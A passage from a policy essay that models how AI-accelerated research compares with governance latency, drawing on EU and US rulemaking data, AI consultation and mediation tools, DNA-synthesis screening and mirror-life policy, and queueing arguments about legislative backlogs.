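| Implementing | Time people need to understand and comply, and sometimes lawsuits | Writing guidance |

Noticing falls outside governance latency, so the other seven steps make up the five years.

The European Union provides a rough measure of how much disagreement slows lawmaking. Its Parliament and its Council, which represents the member governments, have to agree on the same text. *Adoption of OLP acts* (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025) counts 973 three-way negotiating meetings between them and the European Commission from 2019 to 2024. Laws from that period took an average of 17 months if the two sides agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). Much of the 22-month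 difference probably came from disagreement, since both groups of laws went through the same institutions, though laws that need a second reading may also be more complicated.

Disagreement can stop a rule even when the text is short and experts write it. American federal courts have been trying to write their own rules for AI. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes disputes over the burden on lawyers and the definition of AI, and officials are now close to shelving the project. A faster drafting tool would have produced more versions without settling these disputes.

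Fixed dates can also limit how much AI speeds up lawmaking. In early 2024, the EU had 102 unfinished laws and an election coming in June. Table.Media reported that negotiators had to finish by 9 February so that translators and lawyers could prepare the texts for the Parliament's last pre-election session, which began on 22 April. AI could do much of that translation and checking in less than ten weeks. But for a law still in dispute in February, the faster work would probably have given negotiators more weeks to bargain without changing the date of the final vote.

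### How much of the time is analysis

Published figures for how long American agencies take to make rules seem to contradict one another. GAO, the congressional audit office, found in 2009 that 16 rules it examined had taken about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. The Cato Institute puts the median at 401 days, and FR Tracker's *Regulatory Velocity* gives an average of 206 days for recently completed rules.

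Part of the explanation is that the sources start counting at different points. FR Tracker counts from the formal proposal, and Cato from the first notice in a public agenda of planned rules. Much of the work can come earlier. In a flow chart, OSHA, the American workplace-safety agency, allows 12 to 36 months for preliminary work alone. A few very slow rules also raise an average much more than a median, and 1.7 per cent of the rules in Cato's sample took more than ten years.

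In all these cases, Congress had already given the agency the power to make the rule. A wholly new hazard may need a new statute first, so the five years in the running example is plausible but not measured.

None of these sources separates analysis from waiting, but figures exist for one stage. A White House office reviews major rules before agencies publish them, and critics often blame it for delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) found that this review took an average of 5.8 per cent of the total time for the most economically important rules, based on data from five years between 2002 and 2012. Abolishing it would have made rulemaking about 1.06 times as fast. Analysis looks like a better target. Officials told GAO that two older statutes, which require agencies to work out a rule's paperwork burden and its effect on small businesses, generally took more of their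 resources than newer White House requirements.

### AI in consultations and drafting

The clearest measured saving comes from Britain, where officials use an AI tool called Consult to sort replies to public consultations into themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 replies to a review of the water industry in about two hours, for £240. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Because checking had become the slow stage, an AI ten times faster would have saved less than two of the 24 hours.

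Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of human experts almost 83 per cent of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55 per cent of the time. This comparison favours Consult, which had two chances to find a match. But on a standard score that compares one pair at a time, Consult still scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, slightly higher than the 0.74 between the groups. Officials also read the replies from the main interested organisations themselves.

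The government hopes that Consult will save 75,000 days of staff work a year. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, another British government page, puts the number of consultations at around 500 a year, so the saving would be about 150 days of work for each, or six weeks for a team of five. Large consultations can take months to analyse, but the average law would arrive only weeks sooner.

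There are ambitious targets for drafting rules faster with AI, but few measurements. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, with Google's Gemini producing a first version in 20 minutes. The department's general counsel told colleagues, "We want good enough." At a demonstration, the presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The document it produced looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that the legal text seemed to be missing. Staff worried about errors in rules that keep aircraft and gas pipelines safe, and the department had recently lost more than 100 of the lawyers who might catch them.

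Even if the department meets its target, the White House review that follows typically takes about two and a half months, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*. That is more than twice the time the department allows for all the earlier steps.

Other agencies have reported similar tools. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) describes several that sort public comments and one at the Treasury that finds rules to repeal and drafts the documents. Nobody outside government can easily tell how much time these tools save. The law professor Bridget Dooling notes in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge which rules they used AI to write.

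Nuclear licensing is a better sign of what AI can do for analysis. An official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said in June that AI was cutting months off reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). But licensing reviewers check an application against existing rules and do not have to find a majority for those rules.

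Some policymakers also ask AI models to interpret and even score bills. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that the results vary with the model and the wording of the request, and that the value judgements behind a score are rarely visible. Their tool shows how strongly a bill emphasises goals such as security or civil rights, and leaves legislators to decide how much each goal should count.

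### A law in 3.4 years

If analysis takes up 40 per cent of the five years in the running example and AI does it five times as fast, the two years of analysis shrink to 0.4 years. The other three years stay the same, so the rules take effect after 3.4 years, and lawmaking as a whole is about 1.5 times as fast. The law would still take at least three years however fast the analysis became.

Nobody has measured the share, so the table shows what happens if it is smaller or larger.

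| Analysis as a share of lawmaking | Years if analysis is five times faster | Years if analysis takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.2 | 4 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 2 |

In the example with three years of fixed laboratory time, research takes 3.7 years. If lawmaking starts after the research ends, the two together now take 7.1 years instead of 8.7.

Lawsuits could undo some of this gain. Former federal officials warn that courts may overturn rules that agencies wrote with AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Suppose courts strike down 32 per cent of the faster rules, lawmakers have to start over each time, and the slower rules always survive. The average time to a lasting rule would then be back to five years.

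### A faster mediator for the same people

The three slow years include bargaining and consultation, in which people have to understand one another's positions. Researchers have tried to speed this up with AI mediators. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which a Google DeepMind team presented in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher of public debate.

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. One AI model drafts statements that might express their common ground, and another predicts how each person would rank them. The system uses these predicted rankings as votes in a simulated election and shows the group the top statements. The participants rank these and criticise the winner, and the system then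 revises it.

In the 2024 study, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators more than 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The AI wrote a statement in seconds, while a human mediator needed several minutes. But a round on one question still lasted about 15 minutes because people had to write, read and rank, so even an instant mediator could hardly shorten it further.

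The larger gain may be in how many people can take part. Tessler and colleagues imagine a thousand residents at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The system would look for common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, and finally among all hundred. If each level took as long as a round in the study, a thousand people could finish in 45 minutes. This is the kind of gain Gustafson described, in which a bigger job is done in the same time. The approach has not yet been shown to work. Tessler and colleagues worry that statements for very large groups would be bland, and that people would struggle to check whether the statements were faithful.

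Later experiments have had mixed results. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities. Their average satisfaction was 4.5 with or without an AI facilitator, and they felt about equally well heard. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a deeper objection from a critic named Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself, since Habermas did not think that people should deliberate in order to reach consensus.

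AI would save participants' time only if it took part for them. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public website where an AI agent interviews its user, remembers the answers and then joins debates in the user's absence. The agents' opinions were more alike than those that users gave through an interview on the topic. In the most extreme debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the AI models' own leanings. They also found a trade-off between making statements that every agent recognised as its own and making them precise enough for a policymaker to use.

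Users could correct their agents at any time, but they would first have to read what the agents had written, which would take some of the time delegation was supposed to save. If they don't read it, it is hard to see how they have consented.

### More for people to read

AI also makes it easier to write to a government. In May 2026, a go-kart track in Sydney was at risk of losing its lease, and its supporters sent the city council 3,682 submissions with the help of AI. The previous record for an application was 800, according to *Building the Canals Before the Flood* (Scully and Henderson, 2026). The track's operator boasted that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, one person could read them in about 23 hours, so staff would have to use most of the 45 days to record and assess the submissions.

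*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. The cases include comments on environmental assessments in Germany, local planning in Britain and the energy plan in Japan. In most cases, ordinary people used AI to write text and sent it themselves. Cases selected this way can't show how common such surges are, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT existed. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain so far to be moderate.

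Elected politicians are affected too. Kommersant (2026) reported in November that a senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party had told the Guardian that half the emails the team received were partly or wholly AI-made. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists letters to officials, comments on proposed rules and testimony at hearings among 50 activities whose number used to be limited by the effort they took. Lobbyists can use the same tools. Schmitz and colleagues expect AI to make replies to government requests for information more persuasive, and an industry facing a costly rule has the most reason to pay for that.

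Fake replies are an older problem. According to a University of Edinburgh study described in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), the British government received 118,756 replies to a 2023 consultation on restricting vapes, and officials identified 76 per cent as the work of bots. Almost all the bot replies opposed the restrictions, while about 80 per cent of the valid replies supported them. Officials could remove the bot replies because they could detect them. Text from a capable AI is much harder to tell from a real person's, and a real person often submits it.

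Officials can respond by using AI to read the replies, as they did in 21 of the 84 cases. This works better for counting opinions than for finding the few replies that matter. Marcum and Paine, both former federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. The substance of the arguments matters instead, and in a very large batch only a few comments may contain information that would improve the rule. A tool that sorts replies into common themes could overlook those comments.

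The quicker response is to make it harder again to submit comments. Japanese officials blocked some submissions by internet address, and Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests. In October 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, also began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, its announcement, called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. A government that rations comments may silence people whom a new law would affect, whereas rationing papers does little harm to anyone's rights. Fees also deter poor people more than well-funded lobbies.

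In the running example, suppose three months of the three slow years go to reading submissions that officials can't leave to AI. If the number of submissions triples, that reading takes nine months, and the law takes 3.9 years instead of 3.4, which cancels nearly a third of the time AI saved.

### Useful delay and empty delay

Some of the slowness in lawmaking is deliberate, though the calculations so far have counted every month of it as a loss. It gives opponents time to find mistakes and people who will lose from a law a chance to be heard, which may make them more willing to obey it. Tessler and colleagues describe how American doctors, patients and officials rewrote the rules for allocating donated kidneys. After many rounds of consultation, they settled on a ten-variable formula that doctors and patients widely praised. But the process took 20 years, and people on the waiting list needed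 kidneys throughout.

Delay can also prevent errors that are hard to undo. Dickinson argues that lawmakers who act early have to guess how a technology will develop, and may write their guesses into law before anyone knows which questions matter. The argument is weaker for a dangerous pathogen, because waiting could allow an epidemic. It still partly applies, since a badly written rule might stop the vaccine research that would protect people.

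However, much of the delay adds no deliberation. After an American rule passes White House review, it can wait weeks or months to appear in the official journal, according to The Regulatory Review's *Predicting Regulatory Delay*. The review is over by then, so the wait doesn't help anyone improve the text. By contrast, the review itself led to changes in ten of the 12 rules GAO examined. Rules could therefore be published faster without reducing scrutiny, but abolishing the review would save little time and lose those changes.

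Too much procedure can reduce deliberation if it leads officials to avoid the process. Dickinson describes how rulemaking has become so burdensome that agencies increasingly rely on informal guidance and enforcement instead, which the public finds harder to follow or challenge.

Legislatures can remove some empty delay without AI. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) proposes firm deadlines for regulators, with default rules that take effect automatically if regulators miss them. Congress did this for hazardous waste. A default also changes the bargaining, because a company that dislikes regulation can no longer preserve the status quo just by stalling. But legislators have to agree on the default first, and its quality depends on how carefully it was thought through.

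Meeting in person may be another part of lawmaking that has to stay at human speed. During the pandemic, EU negotiators met remotely, and the European Parliament acknowledged that this changed the trust they usually build face to face. Yet it adopted 176 acts between the 2019 elections and the end of 2021, 24 more than in the same part of the previous term. Legislators could therefore keep up their output without meeting in the usual way, though the increase doesn't show that remote bargaining is faster, because the Parliament suggests that a set of 41 proposals for particular policy areas may explain it.

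### Whether better advice can replace time

Better advice might do for lawmaking what better-chosen experiments do for research, if it meant that legislators needed fewer meetings, drafts and later corrections.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each person knew facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining these facts. In some groups, an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. Of the groups with the AI, 56.5 per cent agreed on the best candidate, compared with 32.6 per cent of those without it. Both sets of groups exchanged about the same number of messages.

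The AI improved the decisions without making the discussions noticeably shorter. Better decisions could still save time later. If groups had to start again after every wrong choice, and had the same chance of success each time, they would need about 3.1 attempts on average without the AI and 1.8 with it. Similarly, a legislature that made fewer mistakes would spend less time amending its laws.

But the members of these groups shared a goal, since each earned a bonus if everyone chose the best candidate. Legislators often want different things, and a good summary may only make their conflict clearer. Officials may also have reasons to prefer a bad decision. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, argues that AI in agencies whose incentives haven't changed may produce better-looking justifications instead of better decisions. Nick Caputo, whose more hopeful view Broughel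 was answering, agrees that agencies need the right incentives.

Advice also can't reveal everything about a law in advance. The groups in the experiment already had all the facts they needed, but some facts about how hundreds of laboratories would respond to a new rule on pathogens will exist only after the laboratories have worked under it for a few years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that institutions usually learn by trial and error over decades, which they would not have during a rapid acceleration.

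MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building AI tools for advice and negotiation now and removing the bureaucratic obstacles to using them in government. They also want decision-makers to learn about the likely challenges early, much as Askland advised for lawmakers.

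## How the gap changes when hazards do not wait for laws

The argument's third premise, that law is what contains the hazard, has to cover cases as different as a new medicine, which must wait for a regulator, and a pathogen, which can spread without legal approval.

### Technologies that need approval first

Suppose the law forbids people to use a technology until lawmakers have written rules for it. In the running example with three years of fixed laboratory time, the research takes 3.7 years and the rules take another five, so nobody may use the technology for 8.7 years. As long as people obey, the hazard–governance gap is zero. Slow lawmaking instead hurts those who would have benefited from the technology, such as patients waiting for a drug. Faster research would help them little, because they would still wait eight years even if all the research outside the laboratory took no time.

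Approval usually means a review under existing rules, which takes much less time than a new law. The United States Government (2026) created such a review in July with its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. Federal agencies may no longer fund research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven listed ways. If a project might do so, an independent body must examine it first and should give its recommendation within 90 days where practicable.

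Amdahl's law applies directly to a project like that. If the work takes three years, a 90-day review is about 8 per cent of the total time. If AI does the work ten times faster, the review becomes 45 per cent of the total, and researchers will complain about it much more.

The policy applies only to people and institutions that receive or apply for federal money. It strongly encourages everyone else to adopt similar procedures, but according to a footnote, stopping all such research would require another law.

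Approval also depends on a rule that covers the new technology. Tucholski (2026), in *Rethinking governance of synthetic cells*, discusses laboratory-made systems that range from simple chemical assemblies to cells with a genome. Rules that apply to listed organisms or DNA sequences are poorly suited to these systems, and oversight may begin at the wrong point in the research.

### Research and lawmaking side by side

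When nobody needs approval, research and lawmaking run side by side, and the gap depends on which finishes first. Let *R* be the time the research would take at the old pace, and *r* the fraction of it that scientists have done when lawmaking begins. The remaining research would have taken (1 − *r*)*R*, and at the new pace it takes (1 − *r*)*R*/*s*. The rules take *L*, counted from the same moment. Therefore

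gap = *L* − (1 − *r*)*R*/*s*

or zero if the result is negative, because the rules then come first.

In the running example, *R* is 10 years and *L* is 5. Suppose lawmakers begin when the research is half done, so *r* = 0.5, and AI speeds up all of the research equally. The last column of the table multiplies the gap by *s* to show how much work scientists could do during the gap at the new pace.

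| Research speedup (*s*) | Research left when lawmaking begins (years) | Gap (years) | Research done during the gap (years at the old pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 4.95 | 495 |
| no limit | 0 | 5 | no limit |

At the old pace, the rules arrive just in time. Doubling the speed of research opens a gap of 2.5 years, half the maximum. The gap cannot exceed five years, because the rules would take only five years even if scientists finished the moment lawmakers began. For this one hazard, it therefore makes little difference whether AI speeds up research tenfold or a hundredfold.

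The amount of research done during the gap keeps growing as *s* increases. At *s* = 10, scientists do 45 years' worth of research in 4.5 years. Some of it may produce defences, such as a vaccine, and some may produce further hazards.

The gap depends heavily on when lawmaking begins, which the fourth premise addresses. The next table varies that starting point and keeps *R* and *L* the same.

| Research done when lawmaking begins | Gap at the old pace (years) | Gap with all research 10 times faster (years) | Increase (years) |
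|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| half | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| three-quarters | 2.5 | 4.75 | 2.25 |
| all | 5 | 5 | 0 |

If people recognise a hazard only once it is usable, the gap is five years at any research speed, so AI doesn't lengthen it. The fourth premise can therefore be too strong to support the argument. AI lengthens the gap only for hazards that people notice while the research is under way, and the increase is largest where lawmakers used to finish just in time.

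### What would shorten the gap

Fixed laboratory time narrows the gap. If the research takes 3.7 years in total and lawmakers begin halfway through, 1.85 years of research remain, and the gap is 3.15 years instead of 4.5.

This assumes that the laboratory work is spread evenly. If all three years of it came in the second half, 3.2 years would remain after lawmakers began, and the gap would be 1.8 years. If it all came in the first half, the gap would be 4.5 years again. The gap therefore depends on whether the slow experiments come before or after people can recognise the hazard, which probably varies between hazards.

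| Change | Research left when lawmaking begins (years) | Lawmaking (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.85 | 5 | 3.15 |
| AI speeds up the analysis in lawmaking | 1.85 | 3.4 | 1.55 |
| Lawmaking begins on the first day of research | 3.7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| The remaining research takes twice as long | 3.7 | 5 | 1.3 |
| Faster analysis and a first-day start | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0 |

Each year that people gain by any of these methods shortens the gap by one year, until it reaches zero. The methods differ in how many years they can supply and who has to cooperate.

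Faster analysis can gain lawmakers at most two years here, because the other three go to bargaining, consultation and waiting. Starting on the first day of research can gain them only 1.85 years now that research is faster, compared with five at the old pace. Lawmakers who want more time than that have to start before the research does, when they know least about what they are regulating. In the example, work on a five-year law would have to begin 1.3 years before the research.

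In the table, slowing the research works as well as an early start, but only if everyone slows down, because the gap depends on when the first group finishes. If careful laboratories paused and a reckless one did not, the gap would stay the same, and the pause might also delay a vaccine.

Required approval could close the gap for a whole class of hazards, but a legislature would first have to pass the requirement, which takes *L* like any other law. Once it was in force, a new hazard of that class would face a review of about 90 days instead of a five-year wait for rules. Somebody who means to cause an epidemic will not apply for approval, so the requirement helps against them only if it binds someone else whose cooperation they need, such as a supplier.

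### Harms that need one link and harms that need many

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but "may actually speed up the risks", which is a reason to expect harm before the main benefits. A chain is only as strong as its weakest link, so damaging one link can do great harm. He gives the example of a bad actor using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

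If a payment system depends on ten tasks and AI learns to do one more each year, the benefit of running the system without people doesn't arrive until the tenth year. But a criminal who could stop payments by disrupting any one of those tasks might be able to do so in the first year.

This works well for harms that consist of breaking something, but less well for harms that someone has to build, such as a pathogen, because building them involves weak links too. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones gives the example of a bad actor designing a virus deadlier than Ebola, but design is only one step towards an epidemic.

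Suppose, for illustration, that an attack needs five steps and that a group has an even chance of succeeding at each, so the whole attack succeeds one time in 32. An AI that made one step certain would raise this only to one in 16, while an AI that raised the chance at every step to 80 per cent would raise it to about one in three. For harms that require several steps to succeed, AI that is moderately good at every step is more dangerous than AI that is excellent at one, just as it would be more useful for making medicines.

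Hacking a virology laboratory falls between breaking and building. The hacker breaks one link, the laboratory's security, and may obtain the results of many steps that other people have completed. In this case, Jones's asymmetry depends on how much dangerous work already exists to steal.

A weaker version of the asymmetry still holds for pathogens. Making one into a weapon takes many steps, but fewer than developing a medicine, because a weapon does not need clinical trials.

 

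In the same model, weak links delay changes that need nearly every task automated, but they may not delay a hazard that needs only a few automated steps. Princeton (2026) summarised a talk on Jones and Tonetti's work with the conclusion that weak links could delay explosive growth by 75 years, so humanity may have time to deal with inequality and with AI's existential risks. Such a hazard could arrive early in those 75 years. In his slides, Jones recommends using the intervening years to prepare, and describes spending a third of a per cent of American GDP on safety, about $100 billion, as easy to justify.

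### DNA synthesis: early warning, late rules

If a harm requires every link in a chain of steps, blocking any one link prevents it. For engineered pathogens, many specialists would choose to block the purchase step for synthetic DNA. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes synthetic DNA and RNA as an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. Suppliers can screen orders by checking who the customer is and whether the requested sequence is dangerous before they make it.

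*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) begins its history in 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, showing that the technology could be misused. The table follows American policy from that point.

| Date | Event | Who had a duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Scientists synthesise poliovirus | Nobody |
| Mid-2000s | Private groups develop screening software | Nobody |
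| 2010 | The government publishes guidance | Nobody |
| April 2024 | The government makes screening a condition of research funding | Federally funded buyers, from April 2025 |
| May 2025 | An executive order has the 2024 framework revised or replaced | Unclear |
| November 2026 | The White House issues the replacement | Federally funded buyers, in full from October 2027 |

The 2024 framework barely took effect. According to the Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*, funded researchers would probably have to check their suppliers from 26 April 2025. The executive order to revise or replace the framework followed nine days later, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal health-emergency office.

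The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security group. The White House had given itself about three months, so the replacement took about 18 months in total. Federally funded researchers must now buy from certified suppliers. NIST, a federal standards agency, will test the suppliers' screening tools. Researchers who violate the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years.

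The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must not run a job unless a verified screening tool has authorised it, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Software does the checking, so the required approval need not delay honest users much, although the decision to require it was slow.

No U.S. law yet requires everyone to screen. Senators Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in January. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists a House bill from 31 August as still in committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027, with binding rules within a year.

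On that schedule, governance latency would be only about two years counted from the Senate bill, less than half of what the running example assumes. Counted from the poliovirus experiment, the delay would be about 26 years. Most of that delay came before the current bills existed, so slow legislative procedure explains little of it. When lawmaking starts after a hazard is usable, the gap is the wait for lawmaking to start plus *L*, regardless of the speed of research.

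Open disagreement does not explain the recent delay well either. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) finds support from both parties and from industry, but also gridlock in Congress. In June, researchers, technologists and former White House officials signed an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

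The case supports the second premise, that lawmaking is slow, but it complicates the fourth. People recognised the danger more than two decades ago, but this did not start the process of making binding rules. Some companies screened orders voluntarily, so the gap was never wholly unprotected.

Whether the gap closes in October 2027 depends on how much activity the new policy covers. Liu argues for measuring a government's delay together with the share of activity its response reaches, because a quick response that reaches only a small share can still leave a large lag. The new policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers with some customers the policy binds and some it does not may screen everyone, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Hopkins thinks that access to the American market could spread screening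 abroad without a treaty.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), drawing on *Science*'s coverage, reports that biologists had mixed reactions to the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do its part. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules apply only to new synthesizers, not to the many already in use. Each year of delay therefore put more machines beyond the rules, which is a small-scale example of Collingridge's dilemma.

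Gronvall also noted that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Screening therefore blocks only one route, and Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help against natural epidemics.

### Mirror life: a warning before the hazard exists

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and living things generally use only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms and could, in theory, threaten all life on Earth. Mirror organisms were still strictly hypothetical as of July 2026 (Ireland, 2026, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*).

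In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree, including several who had worked towards creating them. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will government agencies in the U.S., EU, or UK classify mirror biology* (2025) puts the capability at least a decade away. So people can recognise a hazard long before the research is finished, and the fourth premise is false as a general rule.

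The first official response came 19 months after the warning, when the July 2026 policy on high-risk research barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. By comparison, DNA screening took about 22 years to become a funding condition. One likely reason for the faster response is that a ban gives up little, since the Carnegie Endowment notes that by most accounts mirror bacteria lack substantial benefits. Another is that officials were already writing a policy on dangerous biology and could add mirror organisms in a footnote.

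A funding ban is weaker than a law because it doesn't apply to privately funded research and a later administration can withdraw it, as happened with the 2024 screening framework. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against such research, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it yet.

The gap formula shows how much time the warning gave. Suppose ten years of research remained in December 2024, at the old pace, and work had begun at once on a law that took five years to make. The rules would have been ready five years before the hazard. If AI made the remaining research more than twice as fast, the hazard would come first. If AI shortened the research to 3.7 years, as in the running example, there would be a gap of 1.3 years between the hazard and the rules.

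Two years have since passed without a law. If the research continued at the old pace during that time, eight of the ten years remain, and AI could shorten them to about three. A law that takes five years to make would then arrive two years late if work on it began now, whereas it would arrive three years early if AI did not speed up the research. These figures rest on a rough guess about when mirror bacteria might become possible, and "at least a decade" could mean much longer.

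Acting early also has drawbacks. The essay *Mirror Life*, on the blog archive Rogue Scholar, argues that earlier scientific scares led to calls for bans, but the feared disasters never happened and the research proved beneficial. It recommends safeguards and close observation rather than a ban, because research on mirror molecules is already useful and mirror organisms remain out of reach. The historical argument is weaker than it sounds, since precautions may have prevented the disasters. The concern about blocking useful research is more serious, and it depends on what a ban would cover.

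The American policy draws the line at creating an organism. It exempts purely computational research unless that research involves a foreign person, institution or country on a list of concern, and it applies once someone plans to make what a computer has designed. This spares much harmless science, but it also means that the part of the work AI can speed up most may go unreviewed. The policy assigns a government group to monitor that part.

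## Many hazards at once and the total risk

A legislature that takes up mirror life still has DNA synthesis on its agenda, and faster research would keep adding hazards to the list. For a single hazard, how late the rules are depends largely on governance latency, the time one law takes. When hazards arrive one after another, it also depends on *governance capacity*, the number of hazards per year for which a governing body can complete rules.

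A slow legislature can still have a large capacity. If it spends five years on each law but starts a new one every month, it eventually completes twelve a year. A legislature that needs only one year per law but works on one at a time completes one a year. The second would respond sooner to a single hazard, but if ten hazards arose at once and each needed its own law, it would take ten years to pass them all, while the first would take less than six.

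*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a compressed twentieth century in which institutions would have had to handle many problems at once, as well as respond quickly to each. Thirty newly independent states would have formed and written constitutions within a year. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all have formed in less than eight months. Many governments would have had to conduct several of these negotiations at the same time.

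### Little's law and the backlog

Little's law, a theorem about queues, relates the number of laws in progress to the time each one takes. Under this theorem, the average number of items in a system equals their average arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. If 60 customers an hour enter a supermarket and each stays for half an hour, there are 30 customers inside on average.

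John Little published a proof of Little's law in 1961, and *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) gives a shorter one. Suppose *N* items pass through a system during a period *T* and spend a total time *A* there. The arrival rate is *N*/*T* and the average time per item is *A*/*N*. Their product is *A*/*T*, which is the average number of items in the system. Little explains that a person standing in a queue adds to its length and to the total waiting time at the same moment, so *A* measures both.

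Suppose that in the running example a new hazard reaches lawmakers every five years at the old pace of research. Each law takes five years, so lawmakers have 1/5 × 5 = 1 law in progress. If AI makes research ten times faster and hazards arrive ten times as often, two arrive each year, and lawmakers need to have 2 × 5 = 10 laws in progress. Each law still takes five years, but the legislature needs about ten times as many advisers, hearings and hours of debate.

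A legislature may not be able to keep up when hazards arrive faster. Suppose it can pass one law every two years, which is ample at the old pace. At the new pace, two hazards arrive each year, but lawmakers can take up only half a hazard a year. The queue grows by 1.5 hazards a year and reaches 15 after ten years.

Even if no more hazards arrive after those ten years, lawmakers still need decades to deal with the backlog. They finish the first law in year 5 and another every two years, so the twentieth takes effect in year 43. They start work on the twentieth hazard 28.5 years after it reaches them. On average, a law takes effect 19.25 years after the hazard reaches lawmakers, although no law takes more than five years to make.

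Little's law also holds for this whole period. Twenty hazards in 43 years is 0.465 a year, and multiplying by the average of 19.25 years that each hazard spent waiting or in progress gives an average of about nine hazards in the queue or in progress. The long-run version of the law requires averages that converge, which they don't if a queue keeps growing. The finite-period version is exact, but it applies only to a period that has already been measured. Little writes that this puts its users "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". The law therefore can't be used to predict whether a legislature with 15 hazards waiting would find ways to work faster.

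Lawmakers could write broader laws. Four hazards arrive in the two years between laws, so lawmakers would keep up if each law covered four related hazards. They could also choose which hazards to deal with first. Little's law holds for any order, and if every law takes the same time, the order doesn't change the total wait. But it can greatly change the total risk if some hazards are much worse than others and lawmakers can tell which.

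### Risks of waiting and risks of moving

A backlog makes a fast decade more dangerous, but a decade also leaves less time than a century for something else to go wrong. The distinction between *state risks* and *step risks* appears to originate in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*. A state risk accumulates for as long as people remain in some situation. An asteroid, for example, is more likely to hit the Earth over a century than over a decade. A step risk comes with a particular transition and doesn't depend much on how long the transition takes. Bostrom's example is crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger.

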